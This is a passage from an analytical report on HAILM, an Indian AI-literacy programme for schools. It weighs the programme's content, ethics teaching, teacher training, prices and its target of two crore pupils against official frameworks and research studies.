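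Humain Learning's list and HAILM's both include LLMs and agents. The Humain Champs list doesn't include RAG by name, but NotebookLM uses the same basic idea to answer questions from documents the user uploads. Scratch and Blockly don't appear at all.

### Which content will last

A child who started Class 3 in 2026 will finish Class 12 in 2036, while a pupil now in Class 12 will leave within a few months. Content that is useful for only a year or two is therefore much less suitable for the younger child.

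Lessons about principles stay useful longest. One such principle is that a program that learns from examples will pick up the mistakes in them. Another is that fluent text can be false, so a careful user checks it against a source. The first applied to spam filters twenty years ago and applies to current models too, and both are very likely to remain useful in 2036. CBSE's *Curriculum Framework for Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence* takes this approach and promises to combine the two subjects "without dependence on any platform".

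Other organisations that teach children about technology make similar arguments. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity, says in *Bringing AI education to 1.25 million students across Latin America* that young people "need more than access to AI tools". The programme it announces also covers how AI works and its social effects. Google's charitable arm is funding the expansion, so even a funder with AI products to promote seems content with this approach. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Children Safe Playful and Empowering Learning* (2026) reports that Tom Hall of LEGO Education said children should not regard AI as a "magic box" and should have the means to take it apart. LEGO Education has a commercial interest in that view because it sells classroom kits for hands-on lessons, but the view is still sensible.

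Skill with a particular product becomes outdated much faster, because companies keep changing their menus, prices and models. Tricks for wording a request can also become outdated. Telling a chatbot to "think step by step" used to improve its answers to mathematics problems noticeably, but many current models do this without being told. Even RAG, a general technique, has lost some of its uses. Current models accept inputs long enough for a school to include the entire 60-page handbook with each question, without splitting or searching it. The habit of giving a model a reliable source and checking the answer against it would still be just as useful.

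Humain Learning's course page for Grades 8 to 12 lists "Tool Handouts" in place of the guidebooks to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, NotebookLM and Runway that were on its first course page. This course began only 13 days after the first. Its page still has the links on tokens, embeddings, temperature, bias and hallucinations, and the tutorials on two named products, n8n and Canva. The company may have wanted handouts that it could update without changing the page, or it may just have put the same guidebooks under a vaguer label.

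Some tools do last, like Scratch, which came out in 2007 and is still a standard choice for beginners. The ideas it teaches, such as conditions and loops, are older than the personal computer.

Schools also have good reason to teach current tools. Pupils already use them, and a 17-year-old about to start college or a job can use a practical skill at once, even if it stays useful for only two years. IndiaAI's *YUVA AI for All*, the short national course, teaches learners to write effective prompts for the generative tools that industries use today. Robin Hood Army's *ALC Curriculum*, a volunteer group's first draft for children aged 10 to 13, goes further. It tells volunteers that "This is not a coding class" and treats AI mainly as a patient teacher for ordinary school subjects. For a child with no other access to tuition, help with this year's mathematics could be more useful than a lesson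 on how classifiers work, if the help is accurate.

Principles are also hard to learn without a tool to try them on. A pupil who has noticed a chatbot making up a fact about their own town is more likely to check the next answer than one who has only read a definition of hallucination.

The two kinds of content therefore conflict less than they seem to, and a better test of a lesson is whether it would still work if the school changed the product. Pupils could ask any chatbot ten questions about the local area and mark its answers, this year or in 2036, but a tutorial on one company's extension for another company's design software would work only with those products. Some product-specific lessons are reasonable for older pupils, who will use them soon, but there is little reason to include them in Classes 3 to 5.

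By this standard HAILM's list is mildly encouraging, because apart from Scratch and Blockly it names techniques and types of system rather than products. But a teacher could use "LLMs" to teach how prediction works or just how to use ChatGPT, and without a syllabus nobody outside the programme can tell which lesson pupils will get. Yadav has said roughly how much of the content is about ethics and values, but not how much of the rest is practice with particular tools. Schools that sign up for several years should also ask how often HAILM revises its lessons and who revises them.

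## Ethics, safety and dependence on AI

Yadav estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of HAILM's content is about values and ethics. As quoted by The Week, he didn't list the topics in that part or say whether he was counting lessons, minutes or pages. The estimate seems rough, given its wide range, although the range could also reflect differences between the three pathways.

### The ethics share and the official lessons

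The length of HAILM's course is unknown, so nobody outside the programme can convert the percentage into hours. CBSE's ethics units for Classes 6 to 8 total 20 hours over three years. HAILM's course would have to last 50 to 67 hours across those Classes to include 20 hours of ethics. If it is shorter, pupils would get less teaching on ethics than CBSE provides, despite the similar percentage.

Yadav's claim that mainstream education largely lacks these topics is right for only some pupils. CBSE teaches no AI ethics in Classes 3 to 5, and ethics takes up only about 4 per cent of the hours in the optional Class 11 subject. He was wrong about the curriculum for Classes 6 to 8, which CBSE had already published, but hardly any pupils could have taken those lessons by July. NCERT's module for Classes 9 to 12 came out three months after he spoke.

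CBSE's slides for schools list ethics last among the five AI topics for Classes 6 to 8, with bias, fairness, privacy and digital citizenship under it. In the curriculum document, CBSE argues that regular teaching of AI ethics helps pupils check information, detect bias and recognise when their use of AI has become "cognitive over-reliance".

HAILM's curriculum document recommends debates on ethical dilemmas and reflective journals, but the exercises at the end of each handbook chapter are mostly multiple-choice questions, blanks to fill in and short answers. These can test whether a pupil knows what bias means, but not whether the pupil checks a chatbot's answer before copying it. HAILM's organisers have not said whether or how they assess the ethical part of the course.

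### The European Commission and OECD framework

Yadav said HAILM follows the frameworks of three bodies. Two of them, the OECD and the European Union, share a single framework for schools. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* calls it a "common reference", so schools and course providers can use as much of it as they like.

The online version of the AILit Framework lists all nineteen competences, with classroom activities for each. The table gives one competence from each of the four domains, in simplified wording.

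| Domain | Competences | Example | A classroom activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | 7 | Decide whether to accept, revise or reject AI output | Check a chatbot's restaurant tips for the pupils' own town |
| Create with AI | 4 | Analyse how AI can protect or violate intellectual property | Discuss AI music that imitates a famous artist |
| Manage AI | 4 | Decide whether a task calls for AI at all | Walk to a corner of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure", and defend the choice |
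| Shape AI | 4 | Evaluate an AI system against set criteria | Agree what makes a music recommender good, then compare its suggestions for different users |

Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level. For the first competence in the table, pupils at the basic level compare an AI tool's solution to a mathematics problem with the method their teacher taught them. The restaurant exercise is at the intermediate level. At the advanced level, pupils check several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event against primary or secondary sources and argue for the one they would include in a report. Pupils check AI output at every level, but they need more knowledge to do so at the higher levels.

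More than 2,000 people commented on the draft, according to the OECD, and as a result the final version has more about reflection, self-control and healthy limits on AI use. It also keeps ethics within every competence instead of making it a separate topic. Yadav's percentages suggest a course that separates ethics from technology, though he may only have been estimating how much time goes on each. If pupils train a program to recognise faces, find that it fails on darker skin and then discuss who the error would harm, they learn about technology and ethics together. If the discussion comes in a separate unit weeks later, they could easily miss the connection.

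Some of the framework's statements about AI go further than the evidence. Its background notes, for example, state that AI lacks critical thinking and originality and only simulates them. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what would count as understanding in a machine, and a pupil who learns that AI cannot reason may badly underestimate what current models can do. It is safer to teach that AI is not human, because that is true however capable the models become.

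### UNDP or UNESCO

Yadav's third body, the UN Development Programme (UNDP), is a puzzling choice because web searches turn up no UNDP framework for teaching AI in schools. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) is about AI and human development, and includes a global survey in which about 20 per cent of respondents already used AI. The agency has also signed an agreement with AI Singapore to widen access to AI learning in six pilot countries in South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Caribbean. Neither the report nor the agreement sets out what schools should teach in a particular year, such as Class 5.

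Yadav, or the reporter, probably meant UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, which launched an AI competency framework for students in September 2024. UNESCO's framework has four strands: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. Pupils progress through three levels in each strand, called Understand, Apply and Create. The aims are more ambitious than basic AI literacy, as Cedefop's *UNESCO AI competency framework for students* points out, since pupils should eventually help to develop AI systems that are more inclusive and sustainable. (Cedefop is the EU's agency for vocational training.)

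UNESCO's ethics strand starts with dilemmas and what they mean for the pupil personally. One of its goals is for pupils to reflect on their own attitudes and adopt ethical principles as their own, for example by reporting discriminatory results from an AI tool. If HAILM follows UNESCO, its lessons should include something similar, as well as definitions of bias and privacy.

### What following a framework would involve

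A course provider can show that it follows a framework by publishing a mapping, which lists the competences each lesson teaches. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Exploring how well Experience AI maps to UNESCO’s AI competency framework* describes a mapping for Experience AI, a free programme for pupils aged 11 to 14 that the foundation developed with Google DeepMind. Foundation staff compared the objectives of every lesson with every goal in UNESCO's framework, counted the matches under each strand and level, and published the full list.

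Most of the objectives fell under the human-centred mindset and at the Understand level, as expected in an introductory course. The staff also found that their lesson on bias met two of the three relevant goals in the ethics strand, but not the one about personal reflection. They concluded that the lesson was still sound and that they might address the missing goal in later material. A provider that only says its course is "aligned" doesn't have to look for such gaps, and schools can't see them.

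HAILM does not appear to have published a mapping to any framework. PTI's launch report in ThePrint mentions no framework, so the claim rests on The Week's account of what Yadav said. The claim may still be true, because the frameworks are broad and a sensible AI course would cover many of their competences even if its writers had not consulted them.

An organisation with a finished syllabus can map it to AI literacy competences without much work. *Developing students' AI literacy*, an online European Commission course on the European School Education Platform, takes a teacher 15 to 20 hours and includes how to map these competences onto a curriculum. HAILM could start with its pathway for Classes 6 to 8. One entry might match a lesson on LLMs, in which pupils check ten chatbot answers about their own district, with the competence of accepting, revising or rejecting output, at the intermediate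 level. A principal could use the full list to see whether any of the nineteen competences, such as the one on AI's energy use, had no lesson.

Other Indian programmes have written plans. For example, AI Samarth, the Central Square Foundation's AI literacy programme for more than 50 lakh (5 million) pupils, teachers and parents, has its own curriculum framework.

### The AI character for younger pupils

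According to The Week, an AI character on HAILM's platform teaches younger learners that AI is not a human being and should never replace real human relationships. The organisers presented it as a response to children's growing dependence on AI. The competences in the OECD and Commission framework likewise reinforce the point that AI cannot replace human judgement, care or relationships.

HAILM's method is harder to reconcile with the framework, because HAILM's character could serve as an example in two of the framework's activities. In one, older pupils look at screenshots of chatbots and discuss whether character names, "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies are there to keep people using the product. In the other, pupils compare the features that make AI systems seem human or friendly. The Raspberry Pi Foundation goes further and tries to avoid anthropomorphism (giving human traits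 to things that aren't human) "at all costs" in Experience AI, including in its pictures and wording.

There is still a reasonable case for using the character. Eight-year-olds pay attention to characters and are used to learning from puppets and cartoons that they know aren't real people. The character could also chat pleasantly for a minute and then explain that it has no family, doesn't get lonely when the tablet is off, and would say the same friendly words to any child. Children might remember this better than if a teacher told them.

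Whether this works probably depends on the type of character. The organisers haven't disclosed whether it is a cartoon with recorded lines or a live chatbot. Writers control every word of a recording, but a child can ask a chatbot "Do you like me?" or confide that nobody played with them at break, and a warm reply could undo the lesson. A carefully designed chatbot would give short, plain answers to personal questions and direct the child to a teacher or parent. It would also leave out features that encourage attachment, such as greeting a child with "I missed you".

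### How children regard chatbots

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested something close to this in *"I am here for you"*, an experiment with 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Each person read two versions of a conversation in which a chatbot responded to an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot used warm, personal language and expressed commitment to the user. In the other, it stated that it was not human and kept to information.

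The adolescents rated the warm chatbot as more human-like, more trustworthy and emotionally closer, but found the two about equally helpful. More of them preferred the warm chatbot, and those who did had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the rest. The experiment suggests that a chatbot seems less like a person when it states plainly what it is, and that its advice seems no less useful. It also suggests that the adolescents most at risk of dependence will be the least attracted to such a chatbot. The participants only read transcripts and were older than HAILM's youngest pupils, so the results are a rough guide to how an eight-year-old would see a talking character.

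Surveys show that many children already use chatbots for company. The American non-profit Common Sense Media (2025) surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion (a chatbot used for personal conversation) and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to real friends, although most still spent more time with friends.

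The British charity Internet Matters (2025) included younger children in *Me, Myself & AI*, a survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. Among those who used chatbots, 35 per cent said talking to one was like talking to a friend, as did 50 per cent of vulnerable children, such as those with special educational needs. Both surveys come from rich countries, and Indian children may differ, especially where several people share one phone.

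A child who says a chatbot is like a friend doesn't necessarily believe it is a person. Many of these children presumably know that AI isn't human, but use it for company anyway because it is always available and never makes fun of them. HAILM's message that AI isn't human is therefore easier to teach than its message that AI shouldn't replace real relationships, which a lonely child can follow only by giving something up. The child is much more likely to do so if an adult at the school notices the loneliness.

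### Cheating

Cheating was one of the worries Jain named. Early evidence on it from the United States was less alarming than many teachers expected. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared anonymous surveys from three high schools before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share of pupils who admitted to some form of cheating was already high and stayed about the same. But the later surveys date from 2023, when chatbots were much weaker and fewer pupils used them, so they are poor evidence about cheating in 2026.

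Schools elsewhere are also responding with lessons. The Star's *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026) describes teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, meeting before the new school year to discuss bringing AI into the classroom, and says that for many schools AI literacy means helping children see chatbots' flaws. These flaws are worth teaching, but they are a weak argument against cheating, because a pupil who avoids copying only because the chatbot might be wrong has less reason to hold back as the models improve. The better reason is that pupils who copy don't learn to do the work, whether they copy from a chatbot or a clever classmate.

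### Learning with and without AI help

Over-reliance is a separate problem from cheating, since a pupil can follow every rule and still let a chatbot do the thinking. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After a mathematics lesson, some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Others used a version that had teachers' notes on each problem and was told to give hints instead of answers. A third group had only their books and notes. All three groups then took a test without any help.

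| Group | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Test score without AI, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot seemed to do well during practice but learned less. Many just asked it for the answer. On average, they did not think they had learned less than the others. The version that gave hints removed most of the harm, but pupils who used it did no better on the test than those with books. GPT-4 often got the problems wrong, which a current model would rarely do. Greater accuracy would help pupils who read the explanations, but it would also make copying more tempting.

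Well-designed AI help can improve learning. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic at home from a purpose-built AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The tutor took them through the material step by step, without revealing everything at once. These were motivated university students using software designed with expert teachers, so schoolchildren using a free chatbot are unlikely to see the same gains.

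The Turkish results show why it isn't enough to tell pupils not to depend on AI too much. Pupils can't easily tell whether they have understood a solution or just watched a chatbot produce one, so a good lesson would let them measure the difference. Half a class could practise fractions with a chatbot and half with the textbook, then everyone could take a short quiz on paper, with the halves swapping the following week. The results from one class would be noisy, but a pupil who scored full marks with the chatbot and three out of ten without it would see their dependence more clearly than a warning could show them. The OECD and Commission framework contains a milder exercise of this type, in which teams make the same product with and without AI and compare the results.

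Indian pupils have a practical reason not to depend on AI, because they sit their board examinations without a chatbot. But a lesson has little influence on pupils once they are at home with homework due and a chatbot that can answer it. Schools can do more by changing the task. A teacher who asks pupils to explain their homework aloud, or gives marks only for work done in class, removes much of the benefit of copying. HAILM's help with school policies could therefore reduce cheating more than its lessons for pupils, if the policies cover how teachers set and mark work as well as what pupils may not do.

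## Training for teachers and principals

The three parts of HAILM's whole-school approach (a school policy, training for teachers and lessons for pupils) depend on one another. If a lesson teaches Class 8 pupils to say when they have used a chatbot, but their history teacher treats any mention of AI as an admission of cheating, they will soon stop mentioning it. If the school has no written policy, the history and science teachers may give opposite instructions without either being wrong.

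Yadav told The Week that he puts principals and teachers first because otherwise "children may become AI-ready while the adults guiding them are left behind". This is plausible, since teachers set the homework on which pupils use AI, and a teacher who learns something this year can use it with new pupils every year after. But Yadav gave no evidence for ranking adults above pupils. HAILM also needs principals because they usually decide whether a school signs up.

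### What is known about HAILM's training

The organisers have announced very little about the training. The Week says that teachers and principals will get "dedicated training" to bring AI into classrooms and school administration. PTI reported in ThePrint that the organisers plan to expand teacher training, which suggests that some training existed by July. Searches found no details of its length, syllabus or certificate, and it is unclear whether the training comes with the free basic course.

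Jain had done similar work in February 2025, when Jain and two other speakers taught almost 50 school leaders about AI at one of the Heritage schools, according to The Indian School's *Teacher workshop on integrating AI and technology in schools*. The Indian School also describes Jain as a co-founder of I Am A Teacher and Eduxa AI, so Jain seems to have had at least one AI venture before HAILM.

Other providers are more specific about their training. The Hong Kong Education Bureau requires teachers to complete at least 30 hours of training in digital education every three years, and offers principals and teachers courses such as "AI Leadership". In India, CIET, NCERT's institute for educational technology, ran *Empowering Teachers with AI, Phase-III*, which consisted of five live 45-minute sessions in January 2026, followed by an online course and a test for those who wanted a certificate.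 A separate CIET series that month, *Leveraging AI for Transforming School Education*, lasted five hours.

### A school AI policy and a Class 9 assignment

Many principals would probably welcome help with a policy. Schools Week's *We're ready to train leaders to shape AI use in schools* claims that the vast majority of British school leaders feel they know too little about AI to manage it, though the article promotes a training programme for them. Time is another obstacle. In MSA Evolution Lab's *International School of Lusaka’s Strategic Response to AI*, a staff member at the Zambian school says its AI work was repeatedly put off because of deadlines and parents' meetings. The school made progress after it joined a group of schools working towards an outside endorsement. HAILM could set up similar groups for its schools, and principals who work in a group with a deadline might get more done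 than those who receive only a template.

National guidance leaves much of the detail to schools. CIET-NCERT training slides assign policy and oversight to government authorities, implementation and monitoring to schools and teachers, and safe use to pupils and communities. At a minimum, a principal still has to decide which tools pupils may use at each age, what help they may get with homework, how they disclose it, what data they may enter, and what happens when they break the rules.

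The answers should vary with age. A live chatbot is harder to justify in Class 4 than in Class 11, and many AI companies set a minimum age in their terms. Homework rules also need to vary by assignment. Asking a chatbot for a translation may be fine in geography, but it defeats the purpose of a French lesson, where students are meant to practise the language themselves.

Suppose a Class 9 teacher asks pupils to measure their household's daily water use for a week and write 500 words on how to reduce it. The school's rules might apply to this assignment as follows.

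| Decision | Rule for this assignment |
|---|---|
| Tools | One chatbot that the school has approved for Class 9; using it is optional and earns no extra marks |
| Homework | The chatbot may explain how to estimate the flow from a tap and comment on a finished draft; pupils take the measurements and write the text themselves |
| Disclosure | Two lines at the end naming the tool and what the pupil used it for, or "none" |
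| Data | No names, addresses or photographs of the home or family |
| Sanctions | The first time, the pupil explains the work aloud and redoes it in class; the second time, the pupil gets no marks and the school tells the parents |

Suppose a pupil from a family of five reports using exactly 675 litres of water on all seven days. Real measurements would vary from day to day. Indian planners commonly assume 135 litres per person per day in cities, or 675 litres for five people, and a chatbot could easily have supplied that figure. The teacher asks to see the daily readings and how the pupil measured a shower. If the pupil can show real readings, the teacher takes no further action. If not, the offence is inventing data, which the school would punish whether or not a chatbot was involved.

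AI-detection software would be less useful here, because it sometimes flags honest writing as machine-made and cannot check whether anyone measured the water. The five rules fit on one page, and a teacher could explain them in ten minutes. Getting every teacher to apply them consistently is harder, so a principal might have staff discuss a few cases like this one before term starts.

### The government's AI Literacy for Teachers programme

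The national government has its own, much larger training programme. Dharmendra Pradhan, the national education minister, announced the programme, AI Literacy for Teachers, at Bharat Mandapam about ten weeks before HAILM was launched there. Shukla (2026) reports in *IIT Madras’ Bodhan AI to help train 1 million school teachers* that the programme aims to train over a million teachers by 2027. Bodhan AI, a centre for AI in education at IIT Madras, designed the programme. Teachers learn to use AI to plan lessons, make worksheets, translate material and mark work, including handwritten answers.

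Reports differ on what was planned for 5 September, Teachers' Day in India. The introduction to Shukla's article says a pilot in government schools would begin then, but the body says the date was for the "first public cohort". The Tribune's *India launches AI literacy programme to train 10 lakh teachers by 2027* gives a clearer order, with pilots first and the public cohort on 5 September. On that day, India Education Diary's *Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat Launch Four Open AI Models* (2026) reported the launch of four AI models for education in Indian languages, along with a TutorBot and a Teacher Assistant Bot. It is unclear whether any teachers started training that day.

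The pilot began, though possibly later than planned. On 18 November, Amar Ujala's *अब घर बैठे शिक्षक भी एआई में होंगे दक्ष* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, said it was under way in 12 languages and six states, including Uttar Pradesh. In one month, 200 master trainers had trained about 4,000 teachers, who can earn a certificate. To reach a million by the end of 2027, Bodhan AI would have to train roughly 75,000 a month.

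Assam's plans show how training might speed up. According to The Sentinel's *Assam to Train 20,000 Teachers in AI Literacy with IIT Madras Partnership* (2026), 10,000 teachers would take a self-paced course between 23 November and 6 December on DIKSHA, the government's online learning platform. Another 10,000 would join 20 live online sessions of 500 teachers each, starting on 1 December. Each of these teachers could therefore attend only one session, which lasts three and a half hours and includes 2 hours 15 minutes of core training. A trainer can demonstrate a tool to 500 people online, but can't review many of the lesson plans they make with it.

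The pilot results reported so far are counts of teachers trained. The education ministry is working with states and the national government's school networks to assess the programme, but no findings on teaching or learning seem to be public yet.

### Using AI and teaching about it

Bodhan AI's programme mainly trains teachers to use AI in their own work rather than to teach pupils about it. A science teacher with this training can use a chatbot to produce a worksheet on photosynthesis in Hindi and English, at two levels of difficulty, and correct the mistakes before printing it. To teach about AI, the same teacher would need to explain why the chatbot made those mistakes, run an activity such as NCERT's image classifier, and answer a pupil who asks whether the chatbot knows that it is wrong.

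Teachers can learn both to use AI tools and to explain how AI works. Using the tools helps with explaining, because a teacher who regularly corrects AI-generated worksheets will have plenty of examples for class. But a teacher can use the tools well and still be unable to explain them. *Rajasthan Govt Rolls Out AI Education In Schools* (Godha, 2026) describes a pilot in which around 100,000 government school teachers learn to make lesson plans and tests with AI, while their pupils study how AI works, its limitations and digital security. If the teachers' course covers only the tools, it will not prepare them for those lessons.

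The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *AI literacy for teachers and school leaders* is one course on teaching about AI. It takes one to two hours, covers what AI literacy is and how to develop it in pupils, and gives a certificate. That is enough for an introduction, but teachers of HAILM's older pupils would need far more training to teach RAG or agents well.

HAILM seems to promise training both in using AI tools and in teaching about AI. The Week's mention of classrooms and administration suggests the first, and Jain's aim of equipping teachers to guide responsible use is closer to the second. The balance matters most in schools where HAILM's videos and live sessions don't provide most of the teaching. Where they do, a class teacher can manage with less technical knowledge but will still have to answer questions after the video.

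### Whether training changes teaching

Programmes often report how many teachers they have certified. For example, The Pioneer's *Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham trains 3,600 teachers in AI* (2026) gives the number of teachers an Indian university certified through six online sessions but does not describe the teachers' lessons afterwards. Researchers more often use surveys of teachers' confidence, which are also a poor guide to what teachers can do.

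In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared confidence with knowledge among 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The teachers rated their own AI skills and then answered multiple-choice questions set in classroom situations, such as which task suits a high chatbot temperature (brainstorming). The correlations between self-ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, so even the strongest correlation accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Of the 186 teachers who had studied AI literacy before, 75 belonged to a group that rated itself slightly above average but scored average or below. The survey can't show that their earlier courses caused the overconfidence, but a HAILM feedback form on whether teachers feel ready would not be enough to establish what they know.

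*Shiksha Copilot* (2025) studied an AI lesson-planning tool in Indian schools with few resources. One teacher with 25 years' experience had associated AI with "fake videos and images" but came to find it practical, and another was pleasantly surprised that the tool worked in Kannada. Some teachers worried about relying on it too much. These interviews show that trying a tool can change teachers' opinions of it, but they are weak evidence about the quality of teaching.

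The most detailed record of what educators do after training comes from American researchers. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 87 university and college educators who took an online course on AI's abilities and limits, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate answers. The course was designed to last nine weeks, at about four hours a week. The educators then built 214 chatbots for their own work, and the researchers analysed the chatbots' instructions and more than 17,000 messages.

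Thirty-six of the chatbots went on to have real users, although the course didn't require this. But the educators had absorbed some lessons much better than others. All 187 sets of instructions that they filled in told the chatbot what to do, but fewer than 10 per cent dealt with made-up facts and only three mentioned confidentiality. The educators tested ordinary use well but rarely tried to misuse their own chatbots. In 23 cases, users tried a particular kind of misuse on a particular chatbot, such as getting it to write their work for them. The educators had tested only six of these beforehand.

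The failures were often the ones a teacher would most want to prevent. In 92 per cent of the cases where a chatbot gave away the answer, its instructions already prohibited this. The educators knew the right rule but hadn't checked whether it worked. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure what the educators did before the course, so they can't say how much the educators' practice changed. Still, the results suggest a useful exercise for HAILM's teachers, who could spend 20 minutes trying to make a homework chatbot give away answers before their pupils use it.

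Teachers can also use AI in ways that make their lessons worse. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI tool to randomly chosen teachers in a chain of Turkish schools, most of whom used it to prepare lecture material and exercises. Their pupils' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a small drop, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that pupils whose teachers were already weaker were harmed most and also did worse in final exams. Sungu suggested that teachers were delegating their work to the tool. The experiment tested a tool rather than a training course, and good training might have prevented the problem, but the result suggests that programmes may be wrong to count every AI-made lesson plan as a success.

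A trial in Bogotá, Colombia, comes closer to testing tools and training together. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) describes how randomly chosen low-income secondary schools got an AI lesson-planning platform for their mathematics teachers. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* reports that, at the midpoint, teachers' attitudes had changed first and their teaching was changing more slowly. Pupils did better in schools where teachers used the platform more and participated more actively in training. But this comparison wasn't randomised, so the keenest teachers may have been better to begin with.

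Two studies should soon provide stronger evidence. AIR's *Teaching with AI* describes a randomised evaluation of training modules in American public schools during 2026–27, which will measure outcomes for teachers and pupils. The *AI in the Classroom* trial in Lima, Peru, trains primary teachers to use LLMs in their daily work. Its researchers are studying teaching quality and pupils' results, and comparing support from networks of fellow teachers with guidance from people in authority. The trial was due to end on 1 December 2026, and its results may show whether schools should put more effort into engaging their principals, as Yadav argues, or into getting teachers to help one another.

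## Prices, sign-ups and the target of two crore students

HAILM's organisers have given more detail about its prices and targets than about its lessons or training. According to The Week, the foundation course is free for all schools. The advanced courses cost ₹150 for a government school pupil and ₹300 to ₹500 for a private school pupil. The mission had 750 schools signed up at the launch, and its organisers aim to reach more than two crore (20 million) pupils within three years.

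### The announced prices

The highest price is about five or six US dollars, roughly a thirtieth of the ₹14,750 that Humain Learning charges for its summer course. Most families at CBSE or IB private schools could easily afford it.

The Week doesn't say what a pupil gets for the money. A pupil who stayed with HAILM from Class 3 to Class 12 would pay ₹3,000 if ₹300 buys a year's access, or ₹900 if it buys a whole pathway. It is also unclear why some private school pupils would pay ₹500 and others ₹300, and where the foundation course ends and the advanced courses begin. A free course that stopped before LLMs would be much less useful to a 15-year-old than one that included them.

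The state would probably have to pay for pupils in government schools, because these schools don't charge tuition fees in Classes 1 to 8 and many of the families are poor. A state that bought the advanced course for 10 lakh (1 million) pupils at ₹150 each would spend ₹15 crore. Officials would presumably weigh that cost against free alternatives, such as CBSE's handbooks.

### The number of schools needed

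Two crore pupils across 750 schools would average about 26,700 per school. A private school with 2,000 pupils is already large, so HAILM needs many times more schools to reach its target.

The education ministry's school database, UDISE+, recorded about 24.7 crore pupils in 14.7 lakh schools in 2024–25, an average of 168 a school. HAILM's target of two crore students is about 8 per cent of all pupils in India, and around a tenth of those in Classes 3 to 12. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the table shows how many schools of different sizes HAILM would need if every pupil in them took part.

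| Pupils taking part in each school | Schools needed | Multiple of the 750 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 168 (the national average enrolment) | 119,000 | 159 |
| 500 | 40,000 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 27 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 13 |

The first row is too pessimistic for the schools HAILM has now, since private schools under the national boards are usually much bigger than average. With 1,000 pupils each, the first 750 schools would have 7.5 lakh pupils, just under 4 per cent of the target. To get from 750 schools to the 20,000 it would need, HAILM would have to triple its number of schools every year for three years.

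New pupils arriving each year would slightly reduce the number of schools HAILM needs. A school with 100 pupils in each Class has 1,000 in HAILM's ten Classes at any time, but 1,200 different pupils over three school years, because a new Class 3 arrives each year. If all the schools joined at the start, HAILM would need about 16,700 such schools instead of 20,000. But few schools would get every pupil to take part, which would raise the number needed.

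Sign-ups can grow that fast. NeeevAI, an Indian company that teaches AI in schools, started in April 2025 as a dissertation project with two schools. By November 2026 it had agreements with almost 26,000 schools, according to Hindustan Times' *Ed-tech start-up NeeevAI ties up* (2026). But its founder, Arjun Singh Bedi, expected those agreements to bring in only 31 lakh pupils by April 2027, or about 119 per school. At that rate, HAILM would need about 168,000 schools to reach two crore students.

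Expanding in government schools would also bring HAILM many very small ones. News Arena India, citing government data, reports that more than a lakh of India's schools have a single teacher, with 33 lakh pupils in total. If HAILM signed up all of these schools, it would reach only about a sixth of its target.

HAILM's best chance of reaching two crore students is probably to win over state governments, which can bring in thousands of schools with one decision. The target looks very difficult but not absurd, because education platforms in India can reach very large numbers of users. *This Digital Platform is Using AI for Skill Development*, an article from the government think tank NITI Aayog, reports about 1.4 crore monthly active users for ConveGenius, a Delhi company that teaches through chatbots and works in about 40 per cent of Indian schools. However, ConveGenius doesn't mainly teach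 AI literacy, and the number of users doesn't measure how much each one learns.

### Possible sales

HAILM's organisers have published no sales figures or forecasts, so these estimates assume that a tenth of pupils each buy one course. With two crore pupils, sales would be ₹30 crore at the government school price, ₹60 crore at ₹300 and ₹100 crore at ₹500. At HAILM's launch size, assuming 1,000 pupils in each school, sales at ₹300 would be ₹2.25 crore.

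The free course also costs money to run, especially if it includes live sessions. If hosting, support and revised lessons cost ₹20 a year for each pupil on the platform, two crore pupils would cost ₹40 crore a year. To cover that, one pupil in 15 would have to buy a ₹300 course each year. If the cost were ₹5 per pupil, one in 60 would be enough. HAILM could also use donations or sponsorship to help cover the cost.

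A business like this has a legitimate incentive to encourage free users to upgrade, but a principal should find out whether the free course is complete in itself and whether pupils will see advertisements for the paid courses.

### The Olympiad and the final in New Delhi

HAILM's rollout has three phases. Students first take the learning modules. They can then enter a national AI Olympiad, where they solve "real-world challenges". The top 3,000 students and 300 teachers go to a National Grand Finale in New Delhi.

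The 3,000 places in the final would allow four finalists from each of the 750 schools that had joined by the launch. If two crore pupils entered, about one in 6,700 would reach the final. The Week's wording suggests that the 300 teachers will also earn their places, but they may be going to supervise, since one teacher for every ten pupils is a sensible ratio for a school trip.

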